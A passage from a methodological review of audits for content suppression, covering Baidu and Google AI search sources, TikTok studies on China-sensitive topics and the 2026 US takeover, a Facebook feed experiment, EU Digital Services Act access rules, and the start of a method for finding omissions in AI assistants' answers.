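In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) took 500 English queries that people had typed into Bing and translated them into Chinese. They submitted both versions to Baidu and Google from Milan in June and July 2026. Baidu gave an AI answer to 82% of the Chinese queries but only 4% of the English ones, while Google answered about 97% in both languages. Sources can also differ greatly when the answers are similar.

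That is far above the 13.7% for trending searches, mainly because these queries were ordinary requests for information, such as what causes an inflamed pancreas. Google also expanded AI in its search engine in May 2026, according to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, which may have contributed. An overall rate is therefore weak evidence of a search engine's openness unless the queries are comparable.

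In Chinese, Baidu's answers drew on 443 different sites and Google's on 2,843. Li and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every site appears equally often and approaches 1 when a few sites account for nearly everything. Baidu scored 0.895 and Google 0.500. Baidu's most-cited sites were mainly its own, including its encyclopedia and question-and-answer service.

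The paper also reports that one site accounted for 27.1% of Baidu's source appearances, but this conflicts with its stated method of counting each site at most once per answer. Under that method, even a site cited in all 410 answers would account for only 6.7% of the 6,154 appearances. The 27.1% may include repeated links to the same site.

The two search engines shared 103 of the 3,183 sites they cited in Chinese, or about 3%. Yet their answers to the same question had a median similarity of 0.81, on a measure of similarity in meaning where 1 is a perfect match. That was slightly higher than the similarity between Google's Chinese and English answers.

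These results don't show that Baidu was suppressing anything, because the sample was mostly general-knowledge queries and a company may favour its own sites for commercial reasons. Grossman and colleagues found that Google's overviews also cited Google-owned sites, including YouTube, more often than its ordinary results did. The results are more useful as a baseline for testing politically sensitive questions. If Baidu relied even more heavily on its own or state-approved sites for those questions than for ones about health or shopping, commercial preference alone would be a less convincing explanation.

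Answer similarity would be a poor way to find missing facts. The software compared only roughly the first hundred words of each answer, so it could not detect omissions after that point. Even within those words, two summaries of a protest could score as very similar when only one mentioned that the police had killed people.

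## TikTok and topics sensitive to the Chinese government

TikTok, whose parent is the Chinese firm ByteDance, says that in 2019 it revised the moderation rules that had restricted videos mentioning Tiananmen Square. In March 2023 its chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, told the US Congress that TikTok did not suppress posts about Tiananmen or the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom China has detained in large numbers in its Xinjiang region. Researchers have since tried to check his claim from outside the company by comparing hashtags and search results across platforms. They collected all their data before TikTok's US business changed ownership in January 2026.

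### Counting hashtags

The best-known accusation comes from *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023), by the Network Contagion Research Institute, a US group that studies online threats. The institute counted posts under selected hashtags on TikTok and Instagram, a method it copied from TikTok, which had used it in November 2023 to rebut accusations of anti-Israel bias. Because Instagram had more users, the institute expected 1.5 to 2 Instagram posts for every TikTok post. Pop-culture hashtags, such as those for Taylor Swift and the video game *Grand Theft Auto*, had a ratio of about two, but other subjects had very different ratios.

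| Hashtags about | Instagram posts per TikTok post | TikTok posts, as a share of the number expected at 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tibet | 37.7 | 5% |
| Taiwan | 15.3 | 13% |
| Uyghurs | 11.1 | 18% |
| Support for Ukraine | 8.5 | 24% |
| Support for Israel | 6.2 | 32% |

The institute saw a "strong possibility" that TikTok promotes or demotes content according to the Chinese government's interests. But these figures count posts, not views, so a low count is better evidence that TikTok deleted posts, or that few people made them, than that TikTok showed them to fewer people.

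In a critique for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Paul Matzko objected that Instagram and TikTok differ too much to compare by all-time totals. Instagram launched in 2010 and TikTok's international version in 2017. TikTok's users are also younger, and the apps are not available in all the same countries. India, home to the Dalai Lama and many other Tibetan exiles, banned TikTok in 2020.

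A hypothetical example shows how much these differences could matter. Suppose neither platform suppresses anything, and a political cause peaked before 2017. Users made 600,000 Instagram posts about it before TikTok launched and 200,000 afterwards, while they made 100,000 posts about it on TikTok.

1. The all-time ratio is 800,000 to 100,000, or 8 to 1, although the ratio since TikTok's launch is only 2 to 1.
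2. If TikTok's younger users post about the cause half as often, TikTok has 50,000 posts and the ratio is 16 to 1.
3. If half of those remaining posts would have come from a country that has banned TikTok, it has 25,000 posts and the ratio is 32 to 1.

That is close to the real ratio for Tibet, even though it assumes no suppression. Reason's *The Big Flaws in That Study Suggesting That China Manipulates TikTok Topics* also criticised the institute for ignoring Instagram's head start. This objection is weaker for Ukraine, because Russia's full-scale invasion began in 2022, when both platforms were well established. Differences in users and countries would have to explain most of that gap. Matzko also says that peaks in US searches for Tibet in April 2008 and December 2016 boosted Instagram's total, but Instagram did not exist in 2008.

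The institute's pop-culture controls could not reveal the problem, because people were still posting about Taylor Swift after 2017. A better control would have been an overseas cause of similar age unconnected to China, such as the Arab Spring. Matzko suggested counting only posts from a period when both platforms existed.

One unusually high count also needs checking. The hashtag #standwithkashmir had more than 225 million posts on TikTok, about ten times as many as all the US political hashtags in the sample combined. The institute found it hard to imagine that this happened without TikTok's knowledge. Spam or an error in TikTok's advertising tool, which supplied the counts, could also produce such a number.

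TikTok called the methodology flawed, according to NBC News' *TikTok’s content on some political subjects aligns with the Chinese government*. TikTok also said it had blocked the hashtag "China Virus" as hate speech and complained that the institute had ignored this reason. That hashtag isn't on the institute's published list, so it doesn't affect the ratios above. When a TikTok representative told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the study had been debunked, an MP replied that the study used TikTok's own method, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The MP's reply is a fair criticism of TikTok's letter, but it doesn't show that the method is sound.

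### Searching from new accounts

Search results are closer to what users see than hashtag counts are. *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs* (Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the institute and Rutgers University, compared search results on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube in July 2024. The researchers created 24 accounts on each platform, all with US internet addresses and a stated age of 16. Each account searched for only one term, so one search could not influence the results of another.

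The researchers aimed to collect the first 300 videos for each term on each platform. Two analysts independently labelled each video as critical of the Chinese government, favourable to it, neutral or irrelevant, and a third analyst settled disagreements. The last column below is calculated from the study's counts and leaves out irrelevant videos.

| Search term | Platform | Critical | Favourable | Neutral | Irrelevant | Critical share of relevant videos |
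|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen | TikTok | 20% | 27% | 8% | 46% | 36% |
| | Instagram | 57% | 16% | 19% | 8% | 61% |
| | YouTube | 65% | 8% | 24% | 3% | 67% |
| Tibet | TikTok | 5% | 30% | 34% | 31% | 7% |
| | Instagram | 32% | 28% | 36% | 5% | 33% |
| | YouTube | 12% | 14% | 41% | 33% | 18% |
| Uyghur | TikTok | 11% | 17% | 12% | 60% | 27% |
| | Instagram | 84% | 3% | 12% | 1% | 85% |
| | YouTube | 19% | 49% | 28% | 3% | 20% |
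| Xinjiang | TikTok | 2% | 24% | 4% | 69% | 8% |
| | Instagram | 17% | 49% | 27% | 7% | 19% |
| | YouTube | 22% | 53% | 24% | 2% | 22% |

TikTok had the smallest share of critical videos for every search term. It usually had the largest share of irrelevant videos too, but its share of favourable videos was not consistently higher. These differences are much better evidence than the hashtag ratios because the accounts searched at the same time and claimed the same age and country.

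The test conditions still differed between platforms. The researchers used phones for TikTok and Instagram but computers for YouTube, where they left out Shorts, the format most like TikTok. A shortage of relevant videos may also explain some of the irrelevant results. TikTok's search for "Tiananmen" stopped after 158 results, and a search engine that runs out of relevant videos may fill the list with unrelated ones. Comparing only the first 20 results would reduce this problem, since even a small supply of relevant videos could fill them.

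The labels also involve judgement. Videos of Uyghur food, dance and dress could count as favourable, while news reports about anniversaries of the Tiananmen massacre counted as neutral. Analysts disagreed on about a quarter of the Xinjiang videos from Instagram and YouTube. They disagreed on only 1% of the Tibet videos from TikTok, but the Network Contagion Research Institute had reported 13.5% in an August 2024 version. The journal article says the two versions used partially overlapping data, but doesn't explain the change.

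*Algorithm Manipulation* (Krzyśpiak, Kowieski and Mazek, 2026), a study by a Polish team at the research institute NASK, found that the wording of a search can greatly affect how many of TikTok's results are critical. The team searched in Polish from six accounts and recorded the first 20 results twice a week from July to October 2025. Only 1% of results were critical for "Xinjiang" and for "Tibet", compared with 77% for "Tiananmen Square massacre". Someone who types "massacre" is already asking for critical material, while a travel video is also a good match for "Tibet". Without a second platform for comparison, these figures can't show how much of the difference comes from TikTok.

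Krzyśpiak and colleagues suggest that TikTok may have chosen not to suppress Tiananmen content so that it would appear objective. That is possible, but if finding few critical videos and finding many both count as signs of manipulation, no search result could be evidence against manipulation.

### Burying a topic or diluting it

A platform can reduce critical videos' share of the results by burying them or by diluting them with irrelevant or favourable material, so researchers cannot tell from the share alone which method it used.

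In the invented example below, burying moves 40 critical videos out of the first 100 results, and irrelevant videos replace them. In each dilution case, 60 extra videos enter the first 100 and push out existing videos of each type in proportion to their numbers.

| First 100 results | Critical | Favourable | Irrelevant | Critical share of relevant videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 50 | 25 | 25 | 67% |
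| Burying | 10 | 25 | 65 | 29% |
| Dilution with irrelevant videos | 20 | 10 | 70 | 67% |
| Dilution with favourable videos | 20 | 70 | 10 | 22% |

If irrelevant videos are the only cause, 67% of the relevant videos are still critical. That share falls sharply whether critical videos are buried or diluted with favourable ones, but the number of favourable videos rises only with dilution. An auditor can also track known critical videos to see whether they have dropped below other videos on the subject, and count new uploads to find out where any extra videos came from.

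In the data from Finkelstein and colleagues, TikTok had a smaller share of critical videos for "Uyghur" than Instagram or YouTube. Irrelevant videos cannot explain the whole gap with Instagram, because 27% of TikTok's relevant videos were critical, against 85% of Instagram's. They do explain the whole gap with YouTube, because a larger share of TikTok's relevant videos were critical than of YouTube's. For the other three terms, TikTok had a smaller share of critical videos among relevant ones than either rival.

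Dilution doesn't require the platform's cooperation, since paid posters can flood a subject from outside. According to KQED's *TikTok Stacking Algorithms in Chinese Government’s Favor, Study Claims*, the institute argued that much of the pro-China material came from state-linked media and influencers, including travel vloggers. Almost half of YouTube's results for "Uyghur" were favourable to China, although an American company owns YouTube.

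### The argument from engagement

Finkelstein and colleagues compared likes and comments to test whether TikTok's searches returned more favourable videos because users preferred them. Critical videos on TikTok averaged 113,767 likes, about four times the average of 28,152 for favourable ones. Yet the searches returned 250 favourable videos and only 84 critical ones. The researchers argued that if TikTok ranks videos by their appeal, it should have returned more of the critical videos.

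This makes a lack of interest a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out differences in what users upload. Suppose users have uploaded 75 favourable travel videos with 1,000 likes each and 25 critical videos with 4,000 likes each. A search that returns all 100 will show three favourable videos for every critical one, and the critical ones will average four times as many likes, so TikTok's pattern can appear without any suppression.

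Favourable videos were more common than the ratio of likes would predict on all three platforms, by a factor of about 12 on TikTok, 4 on Instagram and 2.5 on YouTube. An abundance of travel videos could contribute to the gap on each platform. Suppression or a different mix of uploads could explain why the gap is larger on TikTok.

Likes also depend partly on exposure. A video with 100,000 likes must have reached a large audience, so TikTok had not hidden the most popular critical videos from everyone. The average covers only the critical videos that the search returned, and a few very popular ones could dominate it. A better test would check whether critical videos ranked lower than favourable ones of the same age, with similar relevance to the search term and similar likes per view.

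The same researchers surveyed 1,214 American adults and found that people who spent more time on TikTok rated China's human rights record more highly. The correlation was 0.33, compared with 0.28 for Instagram, but the difference was not statistically significant. The link with TikTok remained after they controlled for age, politics and use of other platforms. TikTok may affect opinions, or people with favourable views of China may be more likely to use it.

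### Training accounts and recording the feed

None of these searches tested TikTok's main "For You" feed, which selects videos without being asked. An auditor who wants to test the feed must first give it an idea of what the user likes. The largest example comes from the 2024 US presidential election and concerns party politics instead of China. In Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, published in *Nature*, the researchers used this weekly procedure:

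1. They reset 21 Android phones to factory settings and gave each a location and internet address in New York, Texas or Georgia. Only then did they install TikTok and create an account for a user aged 22 to 24.
2. They trained 18 accounts by having each watch up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, for one minute each. They had paired channels with similar numbers of followers and likes. The other three accounts, all in Georgia, received no training and served as neutral controls.
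3. After a day's break, software watched the "For You" feed for six days. It viewed ten videos an hour for up to ten seconds each, and recorded their addresses.
4. They matched Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week, then cut the longer recording in each pair to the length of the shorter one.

Factory resets keep earlier accounts on the same phone from affecting the results. The Polish researchers instead cleared their browser's cookies while using the same six accounts for three months. Clearing cookies doesn't erase the history a platform stores for an account, so earlier searches may have affected later results.

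Of 567 attempted runs, 323 produced usable data. Some phones lost their connection, and TikTok suspended some accounts as bots. The team's own account, *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, describes losing weeks of data from Texas when nobody was available to fix the phones. The researchers also lowered the minimum run length from the preregistered 500 videos to 150. Such losses could bias a comparison if TikTok detected one group's accounts more often, though matching ensured that both sides contributed equally long recordings.

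These accounts only roughly imitate real users, who skip dull videos, rewatch good ones and follow creators. The software treated every recommended video similarly, so after training the accounts gave TikTok little new information about their preferences. This uniform behaviour makes the comparison between groups fairer, but the results may not apply to someone who has used TikTok for years.

### What the election audit found

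The researchers recorded 284,093 recommendations to the accounts. They had transcripts for about a quarter of these and used three language models to label the political videos by party and position. Students checked a sample of 500 transcripts.

Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that agreed with their side than Democratic accounts did (11.8% in one passage of the paper), while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side. These appear to be percentage points. The paper scores each feed as its Republican-aligned share minus its Democratic-aligned share, and defines skew as the Republican accounts' average score minus the Democratic accounts' average. However, the overall skew it reports, about 0.2, appears to fit the sum of the two averages instead, which equals the two gaps added together (0.115 + 0.075 = 0.19).

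A single partisan score would have hidden how the imbalance in opposing content varied by type of video and by topic. Attacks on Democrats accounted for most of the imbalance. They made up 14.2% of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts, while attacks on Republicans made up 5.8% of those shown to Republican accounts. Videos supporting the other party were almost equally common, at 2.9% and 2.3%. Democratic accounts received opposing videos particularly about immigration, crime and foreign policy, and Republican accounts particularly about abortion.

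Ibrahim and colleagues then estimated what the accounts would have seen if TikTok had recommended videos by popularity alone. They repeatedly drew videos at random, favoring those with more likes, views, comments or followers. None of these simulations produced as large a Republican skew as the real feeds had, and many produced a Democratic one. This analysis is stronger than the engagement argument about China because it uses many measures of popularity and predicts the mix of videos directly.

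However, the simulations drew only from videos that TikTok had already recommended to the accounts, so they cannot account for videos it never recommended or show how many each side uploaded. TikTok also has private data, such as how long people watch each video, that could explain some of the gap.

The way the accounts were trained may also have contributed. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican channels were more often run by independent creators. TikTok could have treated these as different kinds of interest, not simply as opposite parties. The audit gives good evidence that new accounts trained in this way received unequal feeds, but it does not identify the cause. Yasir Zaki, one of the researchers, said in *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) that the team had measured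 outcomes, not intent.

An auditor could use the same method to test topics sensitive to the Chinese government. On both TikTok and Instagram, some new accounts would watch videos about the persecution of the Uyghurs, and others would watch equally popular videos about the persecution of the Yazidis, a religious minority in Iraq. The auditor would record how quickly each subject faded from the feed and how many new videos about it people uploaded. If Uyghur videos faded faster than Yazidi ones only on TikTok, and uploads had not fallen, the platforms' different ages could not explain the result.

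## Detecting a change in a feed: TikTok in 2026 and Facebook in 2020

On 22 January 2026, a joint venture with mostly American investors took over TikTok's US business. Within days, many users believed that the app had started hiding videos critical of President Trump. This claim was easier to test than the accusations about China because the alleged change had a known date. An auditor could compare TikTok with itself a few weeks earlier, instead of with an older platform that has different users.

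### What users alleged

The new investors included Oracle, the cloud computing company of Trump ally Larry Ellison, according to NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). ByteDance kept a minority stake and still owned the recommendation algorithm, which the new company planned to retrain on Americans' data under Oracle's supervision. Users therefore had reason to expect the feed to change at some point, whether or not anyone had a political motive.

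Some TikTok users said that they couldn't upload videos critical of Trump or of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), or that such videos got no views. Others said that TikTok was suppressing posts about Alex Pretti, a protester shot dead in Minneapolis, or that their "For You" feeds showed far less politics than before. The app also reportedly blocked the word "Epstein", the surname of the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, in private messages. Senator Chris Murphy and the singer Billie Eilish also raised concerns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom spearheads investigation into TikTok for alleged suppression of anti-Trump content*.

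On 26 January, TikTok's US company blamed the problem on a power outage at a data centre. The Deep Dive reproduces a reply on X from someone who did not see how an outage could limit the reach of posts about ICE. Users also shared snapshots of how the accounts of CNN and the Democratic Party had performed, but these could not show whether the problem was specific to politics, because they left out accounts that nobody would expect TikTok to target.

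### Comparing politics with recipes

*Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (Good Authority, 2026) compares political topics with control topics. Benjamin Guinaudeau of Université Laval wrote it with seven co-authors, including Margaret Roberts, who developed the account of friction and flooding in China. They analysed more than 100,000 public videos, using keywords in the descriptions and metadata to follow each topic from 1 to 29 January. The political keywords were "ice", "alex pretti", "renee good" (a woman killed by an ICE agent that month), "trump" and "epstein", and the control keywords were "recipe" and "oscar".

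Posts on all these topics fell almost to zero on 25 January, when the outage began at about 4 a.m. Eastern time. Posts about ICE, Pretti and Good recovered about 24 hours later. Total views of political and non-political videos also fell sharply at the same time and then began to recover.

The argument depends on the control topics. A chart of posts about ICE alone would have shown a collapse three days after the sale, which would have looked like strong evidence of censorship. Either a broken data centre or a political filter could cause that collapse, but a political filter would not be expected to remove recipes. Other evidence also supports TikTok's explanation. A winter storm cut power across the mid-Atlantic and the South from 24 to 26 January, and three of Oracle's data centres are in Ashburn, Virginia.

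An auditor can quantify the comparison with the exposure-gap formula, using the weeks before the sale as the reference. Raw views can be used here instead of shares, because subtracting the control topic cancels out the platform's total views. The figures below are invented.

| Daily views | Before the sale | Outage only | Outage and filter | Filter after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political topic | 40 million | 2 million | 1 million | 20 million |
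| Control topic | 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.5 million | 10 million |
| Exposure gap D | – | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

If there is only an outage, both topics lose 95% of their views and D is zero. A filter that halves the political topic's views gives a D of −0.69, both during and after the outage. The days after recovery are a better test because there are many more views to compare and a lasting change in policy would still be visible.

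Guinaudeau and his co-authors compared trend lines and did not report a formal statistical test. The trend lines are enough to show that every topic fell almost to zero at once. Whether political videos recovered as fully as recipes did is harder to see, and a test would help, but the data include only four days after the outage.

### When the news changes too

Subtracting a control topic works only if the two topics would have risen or fallen in proportion without suppression. That assumption is doubtful for January 2026, when two fatal shootings gave people new reasons to watch videos about ICE. Suppose that interest in these videos rose by 60% and TikTok prevented 37.5% of the resulting views. Total views would be 1.6 × 0.625 = 1 times their earlier level, so a chart would show no change.

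Some keywords are also harder to compare than others. Few people had reason to post about Pretti before his death, so his name has no useful baseline. Interest in the Oscars rises and falls with the awards season, so "recipe" is the steadier control.

Comparing TikTok with a second platform would help. If views of ICE videos rose by 60% relative to recipes on Instagram but not at all on TikTok, the news alone would be a poor explanation for the difference. Comparing changes over the same dates also removes the effect of lasting differences between the platforms, such as the age of their users. The hashtag totals in the earlier dispute about China did not remove that effect.

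The researchers acknowledged that keywords cannot distinguish between political sides. If TikTok had hidden 300 videos critical of ICE while 300 supportive ones appeared, the count for "ice" would have stayed the same, even though users would have been right that critical videos were disappearing. But this would have required two changes of similar size at the same time, and nothing in the data suggests this happened.

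They also could not see private messages or individual feeds, so they could not test the claim about "Epstein" in messages and could check the claim about "For You" feeds only indirectly, through total views. TikTok could also have hidden a few posts without visibly changing the trend, or suppressed subjects that the keywords did not cover.

### Why a 5% cut would be invisible

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real effect of a given size. Suppose a topic's daily views have a standard deviation of 20% of the average, so on about two-thirds of days they are between 80% and 120% of the average. A filter that removes 5% of views lowers the average to 95% of its previous level, well within that range.

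Averaging over several days helps, but only slowly. The standard error of the difference between the two periods is

SE = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where s is the daily standard deviation and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of days before and after. With 21 days before the sale and four after the outage, the standard error is 20% × √(1/21 + 1/4), or about 11%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the filter only about 7% of the time, so it would hardly do better than if there were no filter at all. To have an 80% chance of detection, the cut would need to be about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 31%.

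Detecting a 5% cut with the same reliability would take about 250 days of data on each side of the change. This estimate is optimistic because it treats each day as independent, while a big news story can raise views for a week. Collecting more videos would not solve the problem, since most of the uncertainty comes from variation between days.

A good control topic can greatly reduce the time needed. If it rises and falls with the topic closely enough that subtracting it lowers the daily variation from 20% to 5%, about 16 days on each side are enough. But if the control varies as much as the topic for unrelated reasons, subtracting it raises the variation to about 28% and doubles the time to 500 days. Recipes are a good control for an outage, which affects everything, but a poor one for ordinary changes in political news.

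A 5% cut could still matter, because on a topic with 40 million views a day it would remove two million, which might include every view of videos about one raid. An auditor who suspected this would do better to track each of those videos than to wait for the total to change.

### California's inquiry and a later audit

Governor Gavin Newsom announced on 26 January that California would investigate TikTok. His team said it had received multiple reports of TikTok suppressing content critical of Trump, according to JURIST's *California governor announces investigation into TikTok over reports of content suppression* (2026). Newsom urged the state's Justice Department to look into them. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of California announced investigation into TikTok over alleged censorship* (2026) listed the matter as "under deliberation" that month, and California does not appear to have published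 any findings since.

A later audit, *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, addressed the weakness of keywords by comparing accounts on opposite sides. It used data from 3 to 28 April 2026 and found no significant difference in reach between accounts. Its comparison of views per follower covered only 17 pro-Trump accounts and 14 anti-Trump ones, so the result rules out only a large bias. At the upper end of the 95% range, a randomly chosen pro-Trump account would have greater reach than a randomly chosen anti-Trump one about three-quarters of the time.

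The study also compared individual videos, adjusting for each video's age and its account's follower count. Pro-Trump videos had about 2.3 times as many plays, but the 95% range ran from 0.9 to 6 times, so the data are compatible with anything from no bias to a very serious one. A more cautious test, designed for small numbers of accounts, gave a p-value of 0.22.

The audit included only 21 videos about ICE, too few to support a conclusion on the subject that had caused much of the anger in the dispute about the takeover. It also had no data from before the sale, so even a clear difference between the sides could have begun years earlier.

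### Facebook's changing control group

When a platform cooperates, researchers can use a much stronger design and randomly assign users to different feeds. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, did this with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. Joshua Tucker, who co-wrote the TikTok analysis, also took part. From 24 September to 23 December, some consenting users saw the newest posts first, while the control group kept the usual algorithmic feed. Both groups lived through the same news, so a sudden event could not explain a difference between them.

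In the Facebook experiment, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. This may not show that Facebook's ranking normally reduces misinformation. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment, which it called "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election.

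To estimate their effect, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta that recorded views of news links from more than a thousand sources. Untrustworthy sources' share of views was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 than in the rest of the year they examined. Because trustworthy sources serve as a control, a general decline in Facebook use would not explain the drop.

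A rough calculation suggests how much this matters for the original result.

1. The experiment lasted 91 days, 51 of them from 3 November onwards.
2. If the emergency changes reduced the untrustworthy share by 24% on those 51 days, they reduced the average over the whole experiment by about 13%.
3. The algorithmic feed's share was 59.1% of the chronological feed's. Without the changes it would have been 59.1/0.866, or about 68%.

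Under these assumptions, Facebook's ordinary algorithm would have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. The effect would be in the same direction but more than a fifth smaller. This is only a rough guide because the two studies measured untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues counted posts from users who had two or more reports against them, whereas Bagchi and colleagues used a fact-checking site's ratings of news outlets. The second study also cannot prove that the emergency changes caused the entire drop, because the amount of election misinformation in circulation was changing too.

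The original authors replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and agreed that readers should not extend the results to other periods. They stood by their overall conclusions and noted their paper's warning that a different ranking system might have given different results. Meta told H. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of *Science*, that it had been open about the emergency measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Thorp also asked Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, who said that Facebook had publicly acknowledged changing the algorithm but that the researchers had not discussed it widely.

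The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than about how clearly the paper described its control group. The election is enough to explain when Meta made the changes, and Bagchi and colleagues offer no evidence that Meta made them to influence the study. Their broader warning still applies to audits of suppression, because researchers publish or register their plans in advance and platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. A company that knew the dates of an audit could switch off a filter until the audit ended.

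The dispute is also a rare case in which outsiders measured a demotion that a company admitted making. They could measure it because the effect was large, the data covered a year and Meta had given them the view counts. Meta has not updated that dataset since 2022, and the public still doesn't know the exact timing or effect of most of the 63 changes.

### Records that would settle the question

After the takeover, a TikTok spokeswoman said the algorithm had not changed. Guinaudeau told NHPR that the company "can say just about anything related to algorithm changes and we can't verify it". He and his co-authors also worried that false accusations could leave a company with less to lose by actually favouring the government, because the public would accuse it of doing so whatever it did.

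Ranking logs would be the most direct evidence if they recorded, for each visit to the feed, which videos were available, how the system scored them, whether it applied a penalty and which ones it showed. If two videos about ICE had the same predicted appeal but a penalty cut one video's score by 90%, low interest could not explain that video's small audience.

A retrained model might rank political videos lower without any separate penalty. The company could detect this by running the old and new versions on the same set of videos and comparing how often each selected political ones. Using the same videos would keep changes in the news from affecting the comparison. The company would need to keep old versions and a dated record of every change.

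Daily view counts by topic and country would reveal less but be easier to publish. They could cover every public video, instead of only those matching a few keywords, and count main-feed views separately from search views. Counts that also separated videos by political stance would show whether supportive videos were replacing critical ones. All of these counts would still vary with the news, so a 5% cut would still be hard to detect.

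Random assignment could detect a change in a week instead of 500 days. Suppose the company removed a suspected filter for one randomly chosen group of users, and the standard deviation of topic views per user was twice the average. With about 25,000 users in each group, a small number for a platform of TikTok's size, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% difference. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* describes a precedent on Twitter. Huszár and colleagues used a randomly chosen group of users without the algorithmic feed as a comparison, and found that the algorithm amplified right-leaning politics in six of seven countries.

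But platforms rarely cooperate with such experiments, as CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) points out. A notice of demotion would be more immediately useful to an individual user, because someone whose video got no views could then tell whether TikTok had restricted it or the servers had failed.

### What European law provides

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers and users some of this access. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), these companies must give researchers access to data, explain their algorithms to regulators, pay for independent audits and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these rules,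 added ChatGPT to the list of services they cover, as a search engine.

Under Article 40 of the Act, researchers who meet certain conditions can get data that is already public on the platform, such as view counts. Those who apply through a national regulator and pass a vetting process can get internal data, which could include ranking records. In both cases the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to elections, public debate and fundamental rights. A study of political suppression in the EU could therefore qualify, but a study of what TikTok showed Americans in January 2026 probably would not.

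Article 17 requires a platform that removes or demotes a post for being illegal or breaking its rules to explain why to the person who posted it. This covers the kind of hidden restriction that TikTok once left out of its guidelines, but not a post that ranks low because the algorithm predicts little interest. The platform also doesn't have to tell the people who never saw the post.

The Commission has enforced researchers' rights slowly. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were failing to give researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The investigation into researcher access continued when the Commission later settled a separate complaint about TikTok's advertising records (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising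 transparency under the Digital Services Act*).

The case against X has gone further, with the Commission fining the company in December 2025, partly because researchers could no longer collect its public data independently and its application process was full of obstacles. X has since promised to provide free access, screen applicants faster and stop banning eligible researchers, in its contract terms, from copying public data automatically. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months from July 2026 to carry this out, and an external audit will follow. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient, particularly its arrangements for the audit.

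Facebook and Instagram users are getting a better way to challenge demotion. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding, and Meta has four months to implement them. According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), people who appeal the removal or demotion of a post will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files. An appeal helps only users who know their post was demoted, so it depends on Meta sending them the notice.

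The preliminary finding in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns a different harm, the "rabbit holes" in which the feed keeps recommending similar and potentially harmful videos. X has promised access to public data, the same kind of information that Guinaudeau and his co-authors already had for TikTok. More of this data would allow longer and more precise comparisons, but telling a demoted video from an unpopular one would still require the platform's internal records.

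## Finding omissions by comparing assistants with one another

An AI assistant's answer is easier to examine than a feed because the person asking sees all of it. The hard part is deciding what the answer should have contained. Noels and colleagues treated a fact as missing from one model's answer if nearly all the other models mentioned it.

Most of the answers come from *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, by Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), who collected them between 11 November and 12 December 2024. The models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V2.5, are about two years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on newer ones. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared a larger set of over 700,000 replies from 15 models in 13 languages. They found "soft moderation", which includes evasive replies, in 14.3% of German contexts and 24.9%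 of Zulu ones. However, an evasive reply differs from a confident answer that omits a fact.

### From answers to omissions

The study covered 2,371 politicians, activists, diplomats, political scientists and military figures. Each model received the request "Tell me about [name]" once for each person, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. This produced 156,486 answers across 66 combinations of model and language. The analysis had four steps.

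1. A language model compared each answer with a Wikipedia summary of the person. It labelled 3.3% of the answers as refusals and 8.8% as hallucinations, such as a description of a political figure as a professional boxer. Removing both leaves about 137,500 valid answers.
2. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked the valid answers against lists of 14 international crimes, 28 human rights and 17 UN development goals. For each item, it recorded whether the answer described the person as helping, harming, both or neither. Its instructions told it to use only what the answer said.
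3. If at least 80% of the valid answers about a person contained the same accusation or praise, the researchers expected every model to mention it.
4. They counted an omission for that person if a model left out at least one expected item.

The lists are broad, so an answer that mentions one massacre and leaves out a worse one may still count as mentioning war crimes. The method can therefore miss the suppression of a particular event even when every other step works.

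### How many models the threshold can catch

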